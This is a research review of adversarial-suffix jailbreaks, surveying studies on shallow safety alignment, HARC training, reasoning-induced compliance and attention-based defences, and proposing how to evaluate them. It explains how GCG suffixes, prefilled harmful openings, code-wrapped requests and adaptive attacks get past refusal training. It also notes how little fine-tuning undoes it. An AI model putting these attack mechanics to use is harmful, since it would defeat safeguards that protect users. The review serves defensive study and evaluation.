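Ordinary safety training does little to help a model stop once it has begun a harmful answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) compared chat models with versions that had no safety training. On harmful answers, the two differed mostly in the first few tokens. When the version of Llama 2 without safety training was given the first few words of a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words. A model can therefore appear safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

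The probability of a harmful answer is roughly the probability of starting one times the probability of continuing it. Suppose these are 0.001 and 0.9. The product is 0.0009, so the model looks very safe. If a suffix raises the probability of starting to 0.8 and doesn't change the probability of continuing, the product rises to 0.72. Training that lowered the probability of continuing to 0.05 would reduce the product to 0.04, even though the suffix would still produce the harmful opening 80% of the time.

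Qi and colleagues suggest why ordinary training leaves the second probability high. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no training in recovering from one.

They gave the model that practice by fine-tuning Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on 256 examples in which a refusal follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Half of the time the refusal came immediately, as in ordinary training. The table compares attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer with GCG attacks on two sets of harmful requests.

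| Attack | Original | After deeper training |
|---|---:|---:|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

Deeper training nearly eliminated the first kind of attack, but GCG kept about half of its earlier success rate on the HEx-PHI requests and 29% of it on the AdvBench requests. After the training, the model continued a harmful opening less than 5% of the time, so GCG should have succeeded less often than that if its suffix only produced such an opening. It succeeded 18 to 19% of the time, so the suffix probably also made the model more likely to continue.

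The training examples began with harmful content, while a suffix usually produces a phrase of agreement. The argument assumes that the model recovers equally well from both openings, which may not be true. But Ben-Tov and colleagues found a similar effect with an agreeing opening. When they kept that opening the same and changed the suffix, most GCG suffixes made the harmful answer more likely than a meaningless suffix did. This result, like the knockout tests, suggests that the suffix still influences the model after the opening.

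Models sometimes recover without special training. In some of the failed GCG attacks that Ben-Tov and colleagues analyzed, the model agrees to help and then declines. Chua and colleagues found that in two kinds of readable jailbreak, the refusal signal returned during the answer but too late to redirect it. These findings are compatible because the attacks Chua and colleagues describe succeeded.

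Neither finding shows how often a model recovers after it starts to agree, which is the rate that matters. If 300 of 1,000 attacked prompts produced an agreeing start and 200 of those answers turned out harmful, the recovery rate would be at most a third. It could be lower, because some of the other 100 answers might be incoherent rather than refusals.

### Training the late signal to matter

Chua and colleagues designed their HARC training to make a sign of harm lead to refusal, both at the end of the prompt and during the answer. For a harmful request, let *p* be the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the harmfulness direction, and *q* the same for the refusal direction. The training penalty is

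max(0, 0.5 − *p*) + max(0, 0.5 − *q*).

If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4, and training pushes the refusal signal up. For harmless requests, the penalty applies when either value is above zero. The method also includes ordinary training on refusals and a term that keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

The table gives average success over four readable attacks and the share of safe requests that the models refused on the XSTest test. "Ordinary refusal training" used the same prompts without the added penalties.

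| Model and training | Attack success | Safe requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), original | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1, ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), original | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, ordinary refusal training | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for much of the drop in attack success, but it made the models refuse many more safe requests. HARC lowered attack success further and reduced these wrongful refusals. Versions that applied the penalty only to the prompt or only to the answer lowered attack success about as much as the full method. Training on signals in the answer can therefore produce much of this reduction, though its benefit is hard to separate from that of the refusal examples.

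HARC helped least against CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code. The attack's success rate fell only from 35% to 29% on Llama 3.1 and from 42% to 34% on Qwen 2.5. Chua and colleagues explain that the method strengthens an existing sign of harm but cannot create one. GCG should be an easier case in this respect, because the instruction's positions keep whatever sign of harm they had. But when a suffix dominates the final template tokens, the penalty on the prompt does not guarantee that those tokens will receive that sign.

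None of the four attacks used an optimized suffix, and Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed with knowledge of HARC. Someone able to retrain the model could also undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

HARC, like the training methods of Huang and Qi and their colleagues, is safety training. The model learns to refuse, or to activate a refusal signal, on examples that researchers labeled harmful. It learns nothing about honesty or concern for other people. A good character might also lead a model to stop when it notices harm, perhaps even in cases that no one labeled, but these experiments can't show that it does.

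### Does reasoning first give character a better chance?

A model that reasons before it answers may restate the request in its own words. That would put a new description after the suffix, where the answer tokens can attend to it. If the model described the request as dangerous in its reasoning, the answer would no longer depend only on the information gathered at the final template tokens.

But reasoning can also make a model more compliant. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four Qwen 3 models on plain harmful requests, with reasoning on and off. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

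| Qwen 3 model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4 billion | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| 8 billion | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| 32 billion | 7.6% | 23.1% |
| 30 billion, mixture of experts | 7.4% | 14.1% |

(A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token.) The models tended to focus on how to do the task, such as writing a detailed tutorial, and to overlook whether they should do it.

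The template may explain part of this. With reasoning off, the software inserts an empty reasoning section before the answer. Yan and colleagues found attention heads in the 4-billion model that attended strongly to this empty section when the model refused. Removing those heads weakened the refusal signal more than removing random heads did. Refusal in this model therefore depends partly on attention to fixed formatting tokens, and turning reasoning on changes the contents of that section.

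Yan and colleagues also found that the kind of reasoning a model is trained on affects how often it gives harmful answers. They fine-tuned eight models on solutions to math problems that contained lazy habits, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess, and all eight then gave harmful answers more often. When they removed those habits from the solutions and kept the length similar, five of the eight models gave harmful answers less often than before fine-tuning. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, the rate rose by 22 percentage points with the habits and fell by 6 without them.

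If reasoning helps a model resist these suffixes, a stable character might help too, because a habit of checking one's first idea is closer to a character trait than to a rule about refusal. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* ranks three reasoning models high for safety, but this is only weak evidence that reasoning helps, since those models differ from the others in many other ways.

Yan and colleagues tested plain requests without suffixes. A suffix could also hijack the start of the reasoning, so whether reasoning helps against GCG probably depends on whether the model questions the request before planning how to fulfill it.

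### A test of character against suffixes

No published study appears to have attacked character-trained models with optimized suffixes and measured hijacking. Such a test could be run on the models Maiya and colleagues released, which include versions of Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters). Qwen 2.5 is a good choice because GCG works on it far more often than on Llama 3.1, where even a strong protective effect would be hard to detect.

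The test needs two models that differ only in the character they learned. One could have the flourishing persona and the other the mathematical persona, since both went through the same training steps. The original model would be a weaker control, because any additional training changes the weights and might stop a suffix from working. Researchers should also check the training texts for refusals of harmful requests and balance them between the two models. Otherwise, they might attribute an effect of ordinary safety training to character. The test should use harmful instructions that both models refuse without a suffix.

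Researchers would then search for new suffixes against each model, using the same number of searches and computing budget for both. They should keep every final suffix, including those that fail, because averaging only the successful ones would hide a model that is harder to attack. They should count each search, rather than each attacked prompt, as one independent observation. With 100 searches per model and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in success rates between suffixes, the difference between the models' average success rates would have a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points.

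Each suffix would get two scores on the model it was made for: its attack success over many instructions and its hijacking strength. Hijacking strength takes little compute to measure, because the model processes each prompt once without writing an answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues used 30 instructions for this, 10 to pick the layer and 20 for further checks. The layer should be chosen separately for each model, in case training changes where suffixes dominate.

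The two scores together would help locate any effect of character. The table describes the flourishing model relative to the mathematical one.

| Hijacking strength | Attack success | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | Character gives no protection against this attack. |
| Lower | Lower | Character may have made the takeover harder. |
| Similar | Lower | The suffix takes over, but something later prevents the harmful answer. |
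| Lower | Similar | The search has found a way to succeed with less hijacking. |

If both scores were lower, researchers could run the flourishing model with the mathematical model's attention patterns to see whether the attacks started working again. If only attack success were lower, they should compare how often the two models begin by agreeing and then refuse or redirect. Testing each suffix on both models would show whether character protects only against old suffixes.

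## Suppressing the takeover, and judging such defences

If an adversarial suffix works by dominating what the final template tokens receive, weakening its contribution there should stop the attack. Two groups have built defenses against this kind of takeover. Both defenses change attention while the model runs, so they need neither the retraining described in the previous section nor a separate detector. They make existing attacks fail much more often, but tests of other defenses suggest that they would do worse against an attacker who knows about them.

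### Hijacking Suppression

Ben-Tov and colleagues designed Hijacking Suppression, which has three steps:

1. Take all the contributions from the tokens of the user's message to the final template tokens. Each one is a token's content multiplied by its attention weight in one head.
2. Pick the 1% with the highest attention weights.
3. Scale those to a tenth of their size and leave the rest alone.

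Suppose a model has 26 layers with 8 heads each, and a 40-token message comes before 5 final template tokens. That makes 26 × 8 × 40 × 5 = 41,600 contributions, and the method shrinks 416 of them. It relies on the suffix tokens having most of the highest weights, because it doesn't detect the suffix itself.

Attack success fell from about 60% to 9.3% on Gemma 2, 16.3% on Qwen 2.5 and 23.7% on Llama 3.1. The models lost at most about 2 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on AlpacaEval. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares answers to everyday requests with those of a reference model.

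The 60% starting rate comes from how the researchers chose the test prompts, and doesn't measure how often GCG works on these models. On Llama 3.1, single-target suffixes succeeded on only 2% of instructions on average. The useful figure is therefore the share of the starting rate that remains, which is about a sixth on Gemma 2, a quarter on Qwen 2.5 and two fifths on Llama 3.1.

GCG fits each suffix closely to one model's exact computation, so changing that computation in any way might cause some of the drop. Scaling down an equal number of randomly chosen contributions would show how much.

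### Why shrinking the suffix's contribution works

The scaling happens after the softmax, so it does not return the suffix's attention to the instruction. In the earlier toy head, the instruction has a content of +4 along the refusal direction but a weight of only 0.05, while the suffix has the other 0.95.

| Suffix's content | Refusal output under attack | Output with the suffix's contribution at a tenth |
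|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (dilution only) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −4 (also opposes refusal) | −3.6 | −0.18 |

With a neutral suffix and equal weights, this head would write 2.0. Suppression does not bring it back to that level in either case.

If suffixes were empty attention sinks, there would be nothing to suppress, so the method's success is evidence that they pass on content that matters. That content may oppose refusal directly. If so, removing it lets the heads that the suffix has not taken over supply enough refusal. The content may also affect the queries of later layers, which could attend to the instruction again once they receive less from the suffix. The attack success rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

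### Attention Sharpening

*Attention Slipping* (Hu et al.) introduces Attention Sharpening, a method meant to restore the model's attention to the unsafe request. It divides every attention logit on the prompt by a temperature *T* below 1 before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each weight to the power 1/*T* and then rescaling the weights to keep the prompt's total the same, so large weights grow at the expense of small ones.

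Whether this helps the request depends on how attention is spread across the suffix's tokens. Suppose one request token has a weight of 0.20, the suffix has a total weight of 0.80, and *T* is 0.4, so the power 1/*T* is 2.5.

| How the suffix holds its 0.80 | Request's weight before | Request's weight after |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 tokens with 0.04 each | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| One token with 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

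Sharpening reverses the takeover in the first row and completes it in the second. If a suffix works through a few tokens acting as attention sinks, the second row models it better.

Hu and colleagues expect both outcomes. They argue that if attention concentrates on the attack text instead of the request, the model may lose track of what the user wants and fail to give an on-topic harmful answer. The attack then fails because the answer is spoiled, and an attack success rate doesn't distinguish that kind of failure from any other.

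They tested the method only on successful jailbreak prompts from GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking, so the attack success rate before the defence was 100%.

| Model | Attack success with sharpening | AlpacaEval win rate without | AlpacaEval win rate with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 28% | 87.1% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 47% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 53% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
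| Mistral (7 billion) | 75% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
| Average | 51% | 83.2% | 80.7% |

The models generated text partly at random, so some of these prompts might have failed on a second try even without a defense. Rerunning them on the undefended models would give a fairer baseline success rate.

An earlier defense, Token Highlighter, did slightly better on both averages (48% attack success and a win rate of 82.9%). It computes a gradient for each prompt to find the tokens that push the model most toward agreeing, then weakens them. Sharpening has the advantage of adding no computing time or memory. SmoothLLM, which runs randomly altered copies of the prompt and pools the answers, cut attack success to 29% but also cut the win rate to 66.1%. Hu and colleagues call that drop in win rate unacceptable, though they compared a stronger setting of one defense with a weaker setting of another.

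These results do not show whether sharpening or suppression is better. The two studies used different model sizes, attacks and starting rates.

### What each defense needs to know

Hijacking Suppression requires the positions of the user's message and the final template tokens, which the software that applies the template has. Attention Sharpening requires only the boundary between the prompt and the answer, plus a temperature chosen for each model. Neither method has to find the harmful request, which would be hard to do automatically in a long role-play.

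Both methods therefore act on every prompt, including harmless ones. A defense that intervenes only when a prompt seems dangerous would leave most harmless prompts unaffected, but it needs a reliable sign of danger.

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains its defense on labeled examples instead, and as few as 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts are enough. The model's weights stay frozen. Training selects 20% of the attention heads and learns a rule for each one that turns the head's query into a positive scaling factor, which multiplies the head's whole output. The factors apply only while the model reads the prompt.

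This defense scales the suffix's and the instruction's contributions within a head equally, so the suffix's dominance score in that head doesn't change. The defense can still work by changing how much each head contributes to the total. For example, if a hijacked head writes −3.6 toward refusal and an intact one writes 2, the total is −1.6. Halving the first and doubling the second raises the total to −1.8 + 4 = 2.2.

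### A procedure for judging them

A defence can easily achieve a low attack success rate by ruining the model. Obidov and colleagues compared their defence, AttentionSwitch, with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 30 examples. The fine-tuned models rejected 96% of attacks, almost the same as AttentionSwitch, but they also rejected about three quarters of ordinary harmless requests. Four of the five fine-tuned models scored about 24% on MMLU, roughly what random guessing would score on its four-option questions.

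A fair evaluation of any defense that changes attention should include at least four tests:

1. New attacks, made against the defended model by someone who knows how the defense works.
2. Harmless prompts that look harmful.
3. Long prompts in which the answer depends on strong attention to a few tokens.
4. General ability, such as knowledge, math and coding.

The evaluation should also include plain harmful requests with no attack. On such a prompt, Hijacking Suppression shrinks the strongest contributions from the request itself. If those contributions carry the refusal signal, the defense could make the model less safe. In the toy head, an instruction that normally contributes 2.0 toward refusal would contribute 0.2.

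#### New attacks

Defences that stop nearly all old attack prompts often fail against attacks adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adapted attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had originally reported attack success near zero. For two defences that rely on careful prompting, attack success rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. On a subset of cases given to both an automated search and human participants in a competition, the search succeeded in 69% and the humans collectively succeeded in all of them.

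None of the 12 defenses rescales attention, so these results don't show that Hijacking Suppression or Attention Sharpening would fail, but they do show that success on old prompts predicts very little. An attacker can also work around a fixed rule, such as a cutoff at the top 1%, once the rule is public.

Some of those defenses target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), a later study of that problem, tested seven of the same defenses. On fixed tests, attacks rarely succeeded against three of the best-performing defenses, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had achieved success rates of 71% to 96% against the same three. The models and attacks differed, but the gap illustrates that any adaptive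 result is only a lower limit on how often a determined attacker could succeed.

Hu and colleagues ran new GCG searches against sharpened models. The average attack success rate was 42% without the defense, 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. Sharpening therefore reduced successful attacks by only about a fifth at 0.4 and by nearly half at 0.2, but lower temperatures also reduce the quality of ordinary answers. Most of the benefit came from models that were easy to attack. At 0.2, the rate fell from 63% to 11% on Qwen 2.5, but only from 11% to 9% on Llama 3.1.

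A standard search against the defended model is also a fairly weak test, and sharpening may make it weaker. GCG relies on gradients, and a sharpened softmax often gives one token nearly all the weight, which shrinks the gradient through the softmax. With two tokens, the weight *a* on one changes with its logit at the rate *a*(1 − *a*)/*T*. At *T* = 0.4, that is 0.625 when *a* is 0.5 but only about 0.0025 when *a* is 0.999. The search can then fail even though a working suffix exists. Evaluators should therefore include attacks that don't use gradients. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend these because they find gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable.

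Obidov and colleagues tested AttentionSwitch against new GCG and PAIR attacks. The table gives the average share of harmful prompts that five models failed to reject.

| Attacks | No defense | AttentionSwitch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed prompts, nine kinds of attack | 28.8% | 3.4% |
| New attacks on each defended model, two kinds | 40.8% | 14.8% |

More than four times as many attacks got through in the second test. Part of the difference may have nothing to do with the attacker adapting to the defense, because the two tests also used different attacks and different training data for the defense. The training data included GCG prompts and handwritten jailbreaks for the first test, but only plain harmful requests and harmless ones for the second. Still, this is the best evidence so far that a defense based on attention heads can keep a good part of its benefit when the attacker adapts to it.

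#### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Some harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, share only a word with a dangerous request. Ordinary benchmarks contain few such prompts, so a defense can do well on AlpacaEval and still refuse many of them.

Obidov and colleagues used 250 of these prompts. The undefended models refused 8.6% of them on average, and AttentionSwitch raised this to 10.1% after training on 30 examples and 13.0% after training on 120. The larger training set also raised the rejection of attacks from 96.6% to 99.1%, so some of the extra safety came with more refusals of harmless prompts.

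Other defenses reduce compliance with harmless requests much more. *Unified Defense for Large Language Models against Jailbreak and Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2025) builds on the idea of attention slipping and weakens the tokens that most encourage the model to agree. It also tested a rival defense that reminds the model to be safe, and with that reminder the model complied with only 53.2% of harmless requests from XSTest. Its own method kept compliance high when adjusting a small share of the tokens, but compliance fell sharply when it adjusted them all.

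How well a defense appears to detect harmful requests can depend on which harmless prompts it is tested against. *TERM* (2026) measured attention entropy, which is high when a head spreads its attention over many tokens. In many layers, entropy separated harmful requests from math problems better than from ordinary harmless instructions, and in some layers it did no better than chance on the ordinary instructions. A defense that relied on entropy could therefore do well in a test with math problems but wrongly flag everyday requests.

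Evaluators also need to decide what counts as a refusal. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) scores a full refusal as 1 and a partial one as 0.5, so a model that answers half of a harmless question and lectures about the rest scores 0.5.

#### Long prompts

Hijacking Suppression shrinks a fixed percentage of contributions, so its effect depends on the length of the message. In a 40-token message, each head has 40 contributions to each template token, so the top 1% averages 0.4 contributions per head, and most heads may be unaffected. In a 10,000-token document, the average is 100 per head. If a head attends mainly to the one sentence that answers the user's question, the method could shrink all of that sentence's contributions through that head to a tenth of their size.

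The answer tokens can still attend to the document directly, so the damage may be limited to how the answer begins. MMLU questions and AlpacaEval requests are mostly short, so they would not reveal this damage. A simple test is to hide a fact in documents of increasing length and ask for it with the defence on and off.

Attention Sharpening should also be tested on long-context tasks where the answer depends on many passages, such as summarizing a report or counting how often something occurs. Concentrating attention might help a model find one fact but hurt it on these tasks.

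#### General ability and grading

A model that accepts harmless requests does not necessarily answer them well. One defense that Obidov and colleagues used for comparison adds a learned vector at a single layer. With this defense, trained on 120 examples, Llama 3.1 still accepted 97% of ordinary requests, but its MMLU score fell from 53% to 34%. AttentionSwitch left MMLU scores almost unchanged on average. *Constitutional adapters* tests a broader set of abilities, covering knowledge, math, coding and the use of software tools.

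The grader can distort all of these comparisons. In *JailMeter* (2026), the grader from HarmBench agreed with the correct label about 80% of the time, but only 53% of the answers it marked as successful jailbreaks really were. A grader from StrongREJECT, another benchmark, caught only 26% of the real successes. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared four graders with human labels on two sets of answers, and HarmBench's was the most accurate on both, at 82% and 90%. So even a relatively good grader can be far off on some data. People should check a sample of the answers, especially when a defense may produce off-topic text that the grader has rarely been given.

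#### Which tests the researchers ran

| Defense | Attacks | Tests on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking Suppression | Existing attack prompts | MMLU, AlpacaEval |
| Attention Sharpening | Existing prompts from four attacks, new GCG searches | AlpacaEval |
| AttentionSwitch | Existing prompts from nine attacks, new GCG and PAIR attacks | 500 ordinary prompts, 250 that look harmful, MMLU |

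AttentionSwitch has the fullest evaluation, and its nine attacks include plain harmful requests. None of the tests in the table targets long prompts.

### What a successful defense would imply about values

If Hijacking Suppression passed all of these tests, its developers would have stopped the attack by changing what reaches a few token positions, without changing the model's values or knowing what they are. Someone running a small open model could use it without taking a view on whether character matters.

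If suppressing the takeover stopped the attack, that would not be evidence that better values could not have stopped it too, because more than one remedy can work against the same problem.

Suppression only shrinks the suffix's contributions and adds no refusal signal, so a model that refuses again under suppression must do so because of something it learned in training. A model that never learned to refuse would presumably comply with the harmful request whether or not the suffix was suppressed. Attention Sharpening depends on training in the same way when it restores a refusal, but not when it makes the answer go off topic. AttentionSwitch is harder to interpret because its own training rewards refusals and may strengthen a weak tendency to refuse.

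Researchers could test this dependence by applying Hijacking Suppression, with the same settings, to two models that differ only in character. The test would need suffixes that, before suppression, hijack both models equally and succeed on both. If more attacks then failed on the model with the better character, its values would be contributing to the defense once the suffix's influence was reduced.
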